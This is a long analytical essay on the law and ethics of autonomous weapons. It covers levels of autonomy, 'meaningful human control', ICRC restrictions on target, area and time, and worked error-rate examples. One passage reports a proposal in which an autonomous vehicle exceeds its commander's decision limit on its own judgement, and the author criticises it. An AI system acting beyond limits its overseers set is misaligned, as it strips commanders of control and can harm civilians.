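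The four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues describe the lock-on drone better than a single level of autonomy does, because the pilot finds and chooses the vehicle and the software carries out the final part of the attack. They also help describe the target list, since the computer does nearly all the collecting and analysing on which the officer's choice depends. They are less useful for comparing the mine with the radar-homing munition, which rate the same on every function even though the mine may stay in place for months and the munition comes down within hours.

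### How long a supervisor has

A human on the loop can protect people only if she has time to use her veto. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away. The missile arrives in 50 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 21 seconds if it flies at 700.

The crew doesn't have all of that time. Assume the system needs five seconds to establish a track and classify the object, and that the gun must open fire when the missile is two kilometres away.

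| Missile speed | Time to impact | Time until the gun must fire | Time left after tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 50 s | 43 s | 38 s |
| 700 m/s | 21 s | 19 s | 14 s |

In 38 seconds an officer can look at the display, ask whether a friendly aircraft is due from that direction, and stop the gun. In 14 seconds she has no time to ask and can do little more than act on what she already knows. If she has just heard that a damaged jet is coming back fast and low, she may stop the gun in time. If four fast missiles arrive together, she has the same 14 seconds for all of them, or about three and a half seconds each. And if clutter from the waves hides a single fast missile until it is eight kilometres away, she has less than four seconds, which makes her veto almost useless.

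The crew still has some control over the gun, but they make their important decisions earlier, when they turn automatic mode on because they expect an attack, or off because their own helicopter is about to land. The ten-level scale doesn't include these decisions. It also puts a system that gives the crew four seconds to veto at the same level, 6, as one that gives them four minutes, and it doesn't account for how well a tired sailor watches a screen.

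### Why the Pentagon's advisers rejected levels

Four months before *Losing Humanity* appeared, the Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts who advise the US Secretary of Defense, told the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) traced most of the Pentagon's scales to popular versions of Sheridan's work. In the Board's view, Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing what a person and a machine were doing at a given moment in a mission, but the armed services had turned it into a series of goals for developers.

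The Board's main objection was that a weapon does not have a single level of autonomy. It carries out many functions during a mission, some simultaneously, and the division of work between human and computer can differ for each function and change from one phase to the next. A drone may navigate by itself while its pilot controls the camera. Using levels also led engineers to focus on what the computer could do alone, although the result depended on how well the computer and its operator worked together. The Board found that this produced brittle designs, which worked in the expected situation but failed or needed extra staff in others.

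It proposed instead that designers ask how the work is divided at each rank (from the operator of one vehicle to the mission commander), how that division changes over time, and what the system loses elsewhere when they automate something. The question about ranks also matters for the law. A pilot who steers a drone by hand to a target from a software-generated list is fully in the loop for controlling the vehicle, but the most important choice was made at a higher level.

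The Board was advising on design and procurement, not treaties, and it wanted the Pentagon to use more autonomy. It worried that talk of levels encouraged fears of machines out of control. To calm these fears, it stressed that people supervise all autonomous systems "at some level", which is true only if supervision is defined so loosely that it covers even a mine. Still, its technical objection to levels does not depend on wanting more autonomy, and it applies with more force to a treaty. An engineer can ignore an unhelpful scale, but a government would have to decide which side of a legal line each weapon falls on.

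This helps explain why few states now want a treaty to name a level. The 2019 guiding principles refer to human-machine interaction, and the September 2026 set of elements refers to human judgement and control. A ban above level 5 would outlaw close-in guns that navies have relied on for decades, yet a manufacturer could bring almost any weapon down to level 5 by adding an approval button. Whether a gun was legal would also depend on how its operator had set a switch.

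### Approving every target

One rule of this kind, that a human must approve every target before a weapon attacks it, avoids most of these objections. It does not require a scale of autonomy, soldiers can understand it without knowing how the software works, and it would apply equally to current and future weapons. It also fits the reasons for wanting a human decision, because someone considers the particular target shortly before the strike and can be questioned afterwards. Vaguer formulas leave each army to decide how much control is enough, but compliance with this rule depends only on whether someone approved the target.

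The drawback of requiring approval is clearest on the ship. If the officer does nothing, a gun she can only veto will fire, but a gun that needs her approval will not, and the missile will hit. She has 14 seconds to approve firing at one fast missile, or about three and a half seconds for each of four arriving together. Singapore raised a concern about air defence in the 2026 talks. She could approve in advance firing at everything that approaches at missile speed during the next ten minutes, but that would be approving a category, much like the officer who sets a road and a pattern for her aircraft. An exception for defence against incoming munitions seems more honest. It would sacrifice little of the rule's purpose, since nobody is inside a missile, although the gun could still mistake an aircraft for one.

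Jamming is harder to deal with. In Ukraine, both armies jam satellite navigation and cut the radio links between drones and their pilots. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported for a Norwegian engineering magazine that pilots still fly the drones by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch. In an interview relayed by HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* (August 2026), Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that many Ukrainian drones have a target lock because pilots often lose the signal shortly before impact. Drones can also lose the signal without jamming. The Hornet, a strike drone that communicates through a Starlink terminal, can lose its satellite connection when it dives steeply.

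A lock-on drone can meet the rule, because the pilot approves a particular vehicle before she loses contact. If she loses contact when the drone is 300 metres from the vehicle and flying at 100 kilometres an hour, it flies without her control for about 11 seconds. In that time, someone might walk up to the vehicle, or the software might switch to a similar one behind a tree. But her decision is far more recent than that of the officer whose aircraft strikes after forty minutes.

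The rule would make a practical difference when pilots lose contact before they can see a target. An expert quoted in *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, described a drone that an operator guides to an area and that then searches for and identifies the target alone. The same report includes a claim that software helps to select and recognise targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics shown in Ukrainian units' videos. Zhluktenko, by contrast, said that all the systems now in use keep significant human involvement, especially in the choice of target. They may be describing different drones, or Zhluktenko may be using "significant" broadly. Neither account gives figures.

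The evidence from the Russian side is thinner. Litnarovych (2026) reported in *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* that a Molniya drone which hit a Ukrainian facility carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, took this as a sign that navigation, target acquisition and attack will all become autonomous. The missing antenna suggests that nobody steered the drone to its impact, but it doesn't show whether the software chose the target or a person picked the building before launch. If a person picked it, the strike might have satisfied the rule.

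Under the rule, an army whose links fail early would have to give up some strikes or find a way to keep the link, such as the thin optical fibre that some drones in Ukraine unroll behind them. Fibre limits the range and can snag or break. The experts in the UNN report had their own reasons for keeping an operator, since a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may make a mistake on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. But these reasons weaken as the software improves, and an army at war will not easily give up strikes that its enemy keeps making.

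Even an army that accepted this drawback could satisfy the rule by having one officer approve 240 targets in a shift. To prevent this, the drafters would have to specify what the officer must know about each target, how long she must have to consider it, and that she must be free in practice to refuse.

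## Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons use the term "meaningful human control" to distinguish real control from nominal control, such as that of an officer who approves 240 targets in a shift. The term comes from Article 36, a British organisation named after the article of the First Additional Protocol that requires states to review the legality of new weapons.

In March 2013, a British defence minister promised in the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. A month later, Article 36 (2013), in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, compared the promise with a Ministry of Defence note from 2011. The ministry had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be entirely legal provided someone could show that the system applied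 the principles of international humanitarian law. Article 36 concluded that a promise of "human control" was too weak, because somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so almost any weapon is under human control in some sense.

Article 36 asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks. It held that the law depends on people who are free to obey or break it, and so rejected the ministry's suggestion that better software might one day solve the problem of proportionality. A paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, called "control" more precise than the "loop" and less passive than "judgment"; *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) quotes the passage. Article 36 (2015) later explained that "meaningful" was meant to exclude a person who presses a button when a computer instructs her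 to. By requiring control over individual attacks, the organisation meant to stop a commander from authorising a long series of them at once, though it accepted that one attack may include several target objects.

Others soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". In 2014, UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* warned that some now meant control over weapon systems and others meant control over their critical functions, such as choosing the target. The difference matters for the radar-homing munition. Its crew controls the weapon in the sense of deciding whether to launch it, and controls the attack if the whole flight counts as one attack, but nobody chooses the particular radar. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's IHRC, defined fully autonomous weapons as those that would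 select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The munition seems to fail that test.

### What the control would require

In April 2016, Heather Roff, a researcher in international relations, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote a briefing for the CCW's experts. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, named four elements:

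- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It should fail gradually instead of catastrophically, and its user should be able to find out why it acted as it did.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome she wants, how the weapon works, and the place where it will operate.
- A person starts the attack while her information is still relevant, and there is some way to intervene in time.
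- People answer for the result, including those in the organisations that produced the weapon.

The officer whose aircraft strikes forty minutes after launch would have trouble meeting the requirement of relevant information. Roff and Moyes are less strict about intervention, which they say may come from "another system, process, or human", within picoseconds if necessary. That is sensible for a ship's gun, but it is surprisingly close to Russia's view that a higher-level control system could deactivate a weapon. Unlike Russia, they also require control at the tactical level, the lowest at which somebody must apply the law, so a general's orders for a whole campaign are not enough. They would let a weapon move from one attack to the next only if a human orders it to.

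They admit that nobody has defined an attack in practical terms. They fear that armies will define the word so broadly that commanders will know almost nothing about the places where their weapons strike, and they want the requirement of control to prevent this. Under that requirement, two hundred aircraft searching a province for a week could hardly count as one attack. It is less clear whether they would count five aircraft searching a district for a day as one.

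Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American security researchers, began with weapons that armies already use. Their paper *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) identified three essential components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information to ensure that they are acting lawfully, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, the weapon's makers have designed and tested it, and its operators have trained with it, well enough to ensure effective control.

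These components do not include a way to intervene after launch. Horowitz and Scharre defended their method in Just Security, an American online law journal, writing that a definition must have missed what is new about autonomy if it rules out many weapons that have been used without controversy for decades.

Artillery is the usual example of an existing weapon that complicates the definition of meaningful control. A howitzer crew cannot see a target 20 kilometres away or call back a shell during the minute or so it takes to arrive. An unguided shell may also land more than a hundred metres from where they aimed. If meaningful control requires watching the target or being able to stop the attack, artillery crews have never had it. Roff and Moyes recognised this difficulty but left open how far existing practice should set expectations for the future.

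However, artillery crews know roughly where and when their shell will land, whereas the crew of the radar-homing munition knows only the area and the hours in which it may strike. The comparison with artillery is therefore a good argument against definitions that require sight of the target or a means of recall, but a weak one against requiring users of autonomous weapons to know about as much as gunners do about the place and time of the strike.

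### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, thought that all these proposals lacked a theory of control. They took one from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who had argued that people are responsible for their everyday actions when the process that leads to the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go out and help a neighbour but still be unable to do it, so he lacks the relevant control.

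Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these ideas into two conditions that a weapon must meet to be under meaningful human control. One of them, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrowed the term from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that you know something is true only if you would not believe it if it were false, and would still believe it if it were true in somewhat different circumstances. A system can therefore produce good results without meeting the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and so would have misclassified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

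To apply tracking to a weapon, we have to vary the circumstances and check whether the weapon's behaviour changes along with its users' reasons.

| Weapon | Circumstances | What its users have reason to want | What the weapon does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-homing munition | A listed radar transmits from an empty hill | Attack | Dives |
| | The radar is off | No attack | Keeps circling |
| | The radar transmits from beside a full school | Probably no attack | Dives |
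| | The radar's crew has surrendered but left it on | No attack | Dives |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | A missile approaches | Fire | Fires |
| | A fishing boat passes | Hold fire | Holds fire |
| | A damaged friendly jet returns fast and low | Hold fire | May fire unless the crew stops it |

The munition responds to a listed radar's transmissions, but not to anything about the people nearby. Whether it fails the tracking condition depends partly on where its crew sends it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow designers to meet the condition by changing the surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars a separate lane away from cyclists. Over a desert that the crew has good reason to think empty, there is no school that the munition needs to respond to, though it would still attack a radar crew that had surrendered. Over a city, it fails the condition, however well it recognises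 radars.

The gun does better because the human operators count as part of the system. If a jet approaches slowly enough to give the crew 38 seconds, they can identify it and stop the gun, so the crew and the gun together respond to the right reason. If they have less than four seconds, they probably cannot, and the system then tracks their reasons only if the captain has already turned off automatic mode because she expects the jet.

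Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon can understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible. She need not be in control at the moment of the strike. We blame a drunk driver even if he could no longer steer properly, because he chose to drink knowing he would drive.

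The officer who launches the munition satisfies tracing if she knows that its receiver detects signals, not people, and that she will have to answer for what it hits. So does a captain who has trained with the gun and orders it into automatic mode. But suppose the munition's engineers know its weaknesses and leave responsibility for its use to the army, while the officer accepts responsibility but wrongly thinks the munition can recognise a school. Then nobody satisfies both parts of the condition, even though nobody meant to misuse the weapon.

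For this reason, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagreed with Roorda, who had argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures. A procedure may oblige a commander to understand the weapon, but it does not ensure that she does. But they sided with Roorda against Asaro, who wanted a human decision shortly before each attack. In their view, a person can be in control from far away and long before the attack.

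Horowitz and Scharre's requirements and the tracking condition can differ on whether a crew has meaningful control. Suppose a trained crew launches the munition at a known radar in a town, after estimating that the civilian harm will not be excessive. Under Horowitz and Scharre's requirements, the crew has meaningful control if its information is good enough to judge the attack lawful. Under the tracking condition it does not, because the munition would still dive if a crowd gathered around the radar after launch.

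The reverse can happen too. Suppose a commander wants a military advantage and knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say the weapon is under meaningful human control, since it does what she wants and she is clearly to blame. Horowitz and Scharre would have to say it is not, because she doesn't have the information to ensure that the attack is lawful.

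The philosophers' verdict may sound odd, but they were asking when somebody is responsible for what a weapon does, and a war criminal is responsible for her crime. The verdict does make tracking hard to use as a legal test, because the commander's bad reasons count as relevant here, whereas the verdict about the town depended on reasons to spare civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about which reasons are relevant, and a government could exploit this by choosing the reasons that its weapon happens to track.

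### An agreed phrase with no agreed meaning

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the phrase had broad support partly because it was vague. Governments can endorse it and still disagree about whether a human must approve every target or whether careful testing and a trained crew are enough. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's university, went further and called the standard useless and potentially harmful unless it is refined.

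Crootof wanted to keep the phrase "meaningful human control". She saw advantages in imprecise terms when states have to regulate a changing technology by consensus. But she wanted a minimum standard, so that no interpretation would give people less protection than humanitarian law already does.

Defenders of the phrase "meaningful human control" mostly admit that it is vague. Roff and Moyes wrote that the word "meaningful" mainly indicates that states still have to work out what form of control is necessary. Article 36 (2016) said it had always presented the phrase as a way to structure the debate. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) called it a placeholder and tried to fill it with more precise duties.

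They can also point out that law often begins with open terms. The First Additional Protocol requires "feasible" precautions without defining the word. When they joined, several states said they understood it to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Military manuals and court judgments have since made such terms somewhat more definite, though still not exact.

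It is a good reply, but practice can clarify a term only if others can see the practice. Article 36 complained in 2013 that Britain kept its legal reviews of new weapons and its rules of engagement secret. If every army decides in private how much control is meaningful, the term may come to mean whatever armies find convenient. Roff and Moyes feared that the same would happen to the word "attack". "Meaningful human control" is more promising as the heading of a treaty article that lists specific duties than as the whole obligation.

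### Control by many people

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the Dutch legal scholar Merel Ekelhof objected that the debate focuses on one operator and one weapon, while armed forces distribute control across a whole targeting process. In a planned NATO air strike, a commander sets the objectives, analysts study possible targets, specialists estimate the effects of different weapons, and lawyers advise. The pilot may then release a satellite-guided bomb through cloud, at coordinates other people chose, and never see the building. The strike seems barely under human control if only the pilot's role is considered, even though many people have controlled some part of it.

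This contradicts Roff and Moyes's claim that decisions higher up cannot replace control at the tactical level. Ekelhof's description of practice is hard to deny, and under a treaty that placed every duty on the last operator, those duties would often fall on the person who knows least. But the process works well for the building because it stays where it is and the analysts could study it beforehand, which they cannot do with a tank that comes out of a wood forty minutes after launch. Planners can still decide what kind of vehicle to attack and where, but this gives them much less control than they have over a strike on a building they have examined for a week.

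Sharing the work also makes it easier for each person to assume that someone else has checked. The engineers and the officer in the earlier example failed the tracing condition in this way. An army that relies on distributed control therefore needs at least one person who understands how the parts work together and has the authority to stop the attack.

### Command instead of control

Some researchers prefer the term "meaningful human command". Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, based her model on the advance care directive, in which patients state how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. She proposed an "advance control directive", in which commanders and experts would decide, without time pressure, what an autonomous weapon is allowed to do later. They would first watch the weapon in simulations, slowed down if it acts too fast for people to follow and sped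 up if it does almost nothing for weeks. Devitt acknowledged that it is an open question whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for this. Another weakness of the analogy is that a commander's directive concerns other people's bodies rather than the commander's own.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues propose a more ambitious version in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026). They start from mission command, a Prussian tradition that many Western armies follow. The commander explains what she wants to achieve and why, and her subordinates decide how to do it. Hepworth and colleagues want to treat machines as such subordinates. They argue that constant human control needs a radio link that the enemy can jam, slows decisions, and makes little sense for a system that an army bought because it could act alone.

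Their example is an unmanned ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed and to notify her, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour on its own initiative, and the commander approves when she hears of it later.

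The vehicle went beyond the limit on what it could decide alone because it judged that the commander's purpose required it. Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is. A weapon that did the same might follow a tank out of the area its officer had approved and into a village. Armies that use mission command tolerate such initiative in a lieutenant partly because he understands what he is doing and can face a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines. They also say that people may not always be able to predict what the machine will do, and propose to shape its decisions through constraints instead.

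Some of their criticism also concerns a narrow version of meaningful human control, which they define as direct oversight with a capacity to intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require neither, and Horowitz and Scharre can accept a weapon that nobody can recall. "Command" differs little from these accounts of control if it means firm limits and a responsible officer. But a version that lets the weapon set its limits aside gives up much of what "meaningful human control" was meant to protect.

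### How "meaningful" became "context-appropriate"

In the CCW, other terms replaced "meaningful human control". UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* shows that the British government was already using "context-appropriate human involvement" in the policy it published with its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The rolling text of July 2024 combined "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" with "appropriate control". By 2025, according to Hepworth and colleagues, the GGE had adopted "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

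One reason for preferring "context-appropriate" to "meaningful" was the objection that "meaningful" is vague. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the United States criticised the older phrase, "meaningful human control", as subjective and ambiguous. Vagueness can hardly be the whole explanation, because "context-appropriate" is no more precise. The older phrase's association with a ban probably mattered as well. In a passage that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, Human Rights Watch noted that nine states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons by November 2015, and wrote that such a ban amounted to a requirement of meaningful human control. Governments that opposed a ban therefore had good reason to avoid the phrase, and a few of them were enough to block it in a body that works by consensus.

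The newer wording usefully allows the level of supervision to vary, since a gun firing at missiles over open sea needs less than a drone searching a town. It also covers both judgement and control, which suits governments that want a commander's decisions before launch to count.

For campaigners, the main loss from dropping "meaningful" is a minimum standard of control. The word implies that some control is too weak to count in any circumstances, whereas an army could argue that, under heavy jamming, no control after launch is "appropriate". Article 36 responded to the 2024 draft in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), insisting that control and judgement "must be meaningful". It described a ban on systems that do not allow for meaningful human control as a red line, and said that only a separate ban on systems that target people would meet its concerns about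 dignity.

But the draft kept part of the older idea. It counted a weapon as autonomous even if a person gave some input after activation, provided that input was only nominal. A weapon would therefore still be autonomous if the person operating it just pressed a button whenever a computer told her to. Article 36 welcomed this rule as a way to close loopholes, and in the same comment it put the newer phrase in brackets after "meaningful human control", as if the two were interchangeable.

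## Control in advance through limits on targets, area and time

The officer who sends her aircraft to search a road never sees the tank it destroys, but she has already ruled out most of the other things it might hit by setting the road, the time and the target pattern. These limits, called mission parameters, give her some control over effects, meaning she can anticipate, direct and limit what the weapon does in a given attack without steering it.

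### What the law requires a person to control

The ICRC thinks the law demands this kind of control. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), it told the September meeting that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. In its view, this duty follows from the existing rules on attacks, because people cannot obey those rules with a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate, direct and limit.

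According to the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which first appeared in October 2025, the officer would have to make her assessment before activating the weapon. The paper treats each strike as a separate attack but holds that all of these attacks begin when a person activates the weapon. The law places its duties on people, and no person takes part in choosing the target after activation. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) give a further reason in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They point out that anyone in the area who fits the target profile is in danger from the moment of activation, even if the sensors have not yet detected them.

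This answers the question of whether the launch or the dive counts as the attack. Before she activates the aircraft, the officer must be satisfied that every strike it could carry out would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for changes she could reasonably foresee. She may be able to do this for one road and one hour, but not for two hundred aircraft over a province for a week. The ICRC concludes that the assessment is possible only under strict limits.

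Its one concession is that when several strikes form a single concerted attack, for example on the radars that make up an air defence system, a commander may judge the military advantage of each in light of the whole. She may not add up the advantages of unrelated strikes just because they happen during the same flight.

Some governments dispute that the law requires so much. At the September meeting, Israel said that IHL does not require a human determination, and that the text should focus on whether the outcome is lawful and leave open how people reach it.

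### Measures on the weapon, its surroundings and its operator

Boulanin and colleagues drew on a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where experts worked through fictional uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. They sorted the possible measures into three kinds:

- Measures on the weapon limit the types of target, the area and time of operation, and the number of munitions it can deliver. Its users might also load a list of schools and hospitals that it must not strike, or a fail-safe that destroys it if it leaves its area.
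- Measures on the environment keep civilians and the weapon apart. Navies can declare a zone closed to civilian ships, and soldiers can put fences and warning signs around a minefield.
- Measures on the interaction of human and machine let an operator watch the weapon, veto a strike or switch it off. She needs a working link, a display she understands and enough time.

The middle category helps explain why armies can use anti-vehicle mines lawfully. A fence does some of the work that the fuze cannot do.

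The experts found no combination of measures that suited every case, but they found that one kind of measure can partly make up for another. A ship's crew cannot properly supervise a gun that is firing at several missiles, so they need tighter limits on what the gun may shoot at and better ways of keeping civilian aircraft away. If the enemy may jam the radio link, the operator cannot count on recalling the weapon, so a narrow target profile and a reliable fail-safe matter more.

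Boulanin and colleagues summed up the aim as "reasonable certainty about the effects" of the weapon where it is used, together with human judgement and intent. They did not say how much certainty is reasonable, or how much fencing off an area makes up for losing the link to the operator. They doubted that limits set beforehand would often be enough by themselves. In their view, IHL seems to require human supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings. Some governments would like to interpret control over effects as allowing much more than that.

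### Two bans and a set of restrictions

In May 2021, the ICRC (2021) proposed turning such measures into binding law. It has kept the same scheme since. A treaty would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable, ban those that target people, and restrict all the others. The restrictions would cover:

- the targets, which would have to be military by nature;
- the duration and area of operation, and its scale, including the number of strikes;
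- the situations of use, so that no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- supervision, with a means of switching the weapon off in time. Where this is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

Diplomats call a treaty that prohibits some weapons and restricts the rest a two-tier approach. This approach makes a definition of human control less necessary. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a statement on the 2021 recommendations, argues that keeping enough human control and judgement will mean prohibiting some weapons and strictly regulating all others. Control is then the purpose of the rules, and a lawyer can ask whether the target profile described people, or whether there were houses in the search area, without having to decide whether an officer's control was "meaningful". In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, even Article 36, the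 organisation that coined "meaningful human control", called the proposal significant partly because of its structure.

The word "unpredictable" is also hard to define. When the ICRC made its proposal, Paul Scharre told Defense One (2021) to expect debate over the meaning of such terms. The ICRC would ban weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Its clearest example is a weapon that keeps learning after launch and so comes to attack things its user did not foresee. But the ICRC also lists weapons that incorporate machine learning, without always specifying that the learning must continue after launch. Engineers train most modern image recognition software on examples and can freeze it before use so that it stops learning. A ban that includes frozen software would outlaw a large share of the weapons that armies are now building, while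 a ban limited to software that changes after launch may outlaw very few.

The ban on targeting people is clearer, and the ICRC has legal reasons for it that don't depend on the argument about dignity. A soldier can become a protected person within seconds by losing consciousness or surrendering. There is no agreed sign of surrender, and some states take a white flag to mean only that the enemy wants to talk. A sensor may have trouble distinguishing a man laying down his rifle and raising his hands from one bringing it to his shoulder. Protection can also depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for his own gain keeps his protection from attack, but one who does it to help the enemy loses it for as long as he takes part in the hostilities. The ICRC adds that an army that released many such weapons at once might leave no survivors among the wounded, which would violate the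 rule against denying quarter.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and those whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The ban would not protect a tank's crew from a weapon whose target profile describes the tank. A weapon that searches for rifles or mobile phone signals is harder to classify, because its profile describes an object but it will find whoever is carrying that object. A court could interpret the word "otherwise" to include such weapons, though the drafters would do better to include them explicitly.

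### Tanks and buses

Under IHL, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature. A hill may become one because of its location, a hotel because troops are sleeping in it, and a bridge because the enemy is about to cross it.

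The ICRC illustrates the difference with a civilian bus that the enemy borrows to carry soldiers, which makes it a military objective, and then returns to ordinary service. The bus is now protected again, but its shape and engine heat are the same. An officer who picks out the bus herself can find out who is on board today, but one who launches a weapon to search for buses of that type cannot build that information into the target profile. The same problem arises with the utility trucks that soldiers often drive, since civilians may be fleeing in similar ones.

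A tank's military nature does not change during the weapon's flight, so the officer's assessment is less likely to go out of date. It can still go wrong, because the crew may have surrendered or the tank may be beside a clinic. Limiting the weapon to military objectives by nature makes it more likely that the object is a lawful target, but does not protect the people around it. The ICRC therefore combines this restriction with the one on civilian presence.

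The restriction would also have a military drawback. Armies move many of their supplies in ordinary lorries, and a drone would not be allowed to search for these on its own. A pilot could still mark a particular lorry and let the drone finish the attack, because the ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely for locking on to a target that someone has already defined.

The rolling texts of May and December 2025 still contained the restriction, but the 2026 drafts dropped it. In August the ICRC proposed one sentence to restore it, and in September it asked again.

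### How far a smaller area helps

An example with invented figures shows what such limits can do. Suppose a munition searches farmland for tanks and carries many small warheads, so it can strike repeatedly. It searches 40 square kilometres, with five civilian vehicles in each square kilometre, or 200 in all. Its software examines each vehicle once and mistakes 0.5 per cent of them for tanks.

The expected number of wrongful strikes is 200 × 0.005 = 1. If the errors are independent of each other, the chance that the munition spares all 200 vehicles is 0.995^200, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one wrongful strike is about 63 per cent, even though the software classifies 99.5 per cent of civilian vehicles correctly.

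| Search area | Civilian vehicles | Error rate | Expected wrongful strikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km² | 200 | 0.5% | 1.0 | 63% |
| 4 km² | 20 | 0.5% | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 4 km² | 20 | 10% | 2.0 | 88% |

If the officer cuts the area to 4 square kilometres, the expected number of wrongful strikes falls to 0.1 and the chance of at least one to about 10 per cent. But part of this gain comes from searching less land. If the army launches ten munitions, each with its own 4 square kilometres, the expected total is again 1.0. The smaller area helps more if the officer uses recent pictures to pick a part of the farmland with no village in it, which she could hardly do for the whole 40 square kilometres.

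A longer search time has a similar effect, because vehicles move. If ten more civilian vehicles drive into the small area every hour, a munition that searches for five hours will have examined 70 in total. The expected number of wrongful strikes rises to 0.35, and the chance of at least one rises to about 30 per cent.

Now suppose that fog blurs the outlines, or that the enemy has set up heated decoys beside farm vehicles, and that the software mistakes 10 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. Even if the officer keeps to every limit she set and the small area holds only the original 20 vehicles, she should expect two wrongful strikes, twice as many as in the large area on a clear day. Her estimate of 0.1 relied on an error rate of 0.5 per cent, which came from tests that may not have included fog or decoys.

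A cap on the number of strikes limits the harm even if the estimated error rate is wrong. If the munition may strike only once before a person authorises another attack, it can hit at most one wrong vehicle. The chance of that mistake may still be as high as 88 per cent, but the officer can learn of it before the munition repeats it. This measure also disappeared from the 2026 drafts. In September, Norway, Nigeria and others asked for its return, and Norway called it a very practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intentions.

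The ICRC would not allow the munition even in the small area, because civilians are present. It also regards an attack as indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, or if she does not know what else might trigger them. A 63 per cent chance surely meets the first condition, but it is less clear whether a 10 per cent chance does. The example also shows why the ICRC needs its ban on unpredictable weapons as well as the restrictions. Limits on area and time reduce the number of vehicles the software could misidentify, but the user cannot tell whether they reduce it enough unless she knows roughly how often the software errs.

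### Missing thresholds and jammed links

The ICRC acknowledged in September that the draft measures did not set a maximum area or time. Its position paper doesn't propose figures either. An army could therefore set a search area of 4,000 square kilometres and truthfully say that it had limited the area.

One good reason to leave out the numbers is that an area that is safe over open sea may be far too large over a suburb. Boulanin and colleagues also warned that writing the requirements for human control in technical detail might be counterproductive. They expected measures that are not tied to a particular technology to suit future weapons as well as present ones. But some treaties do contain numbers. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each submunition is designed to find a single target object and can destroy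 and deactivate itself. The limit of ten is somewhat arbitrary, but submunitions are easy to count. A cap on the number of strikes looks like the best candidate for a numerical limit in a treaty on autonomous weapons, because strikes can be counted the same way in any terrain.

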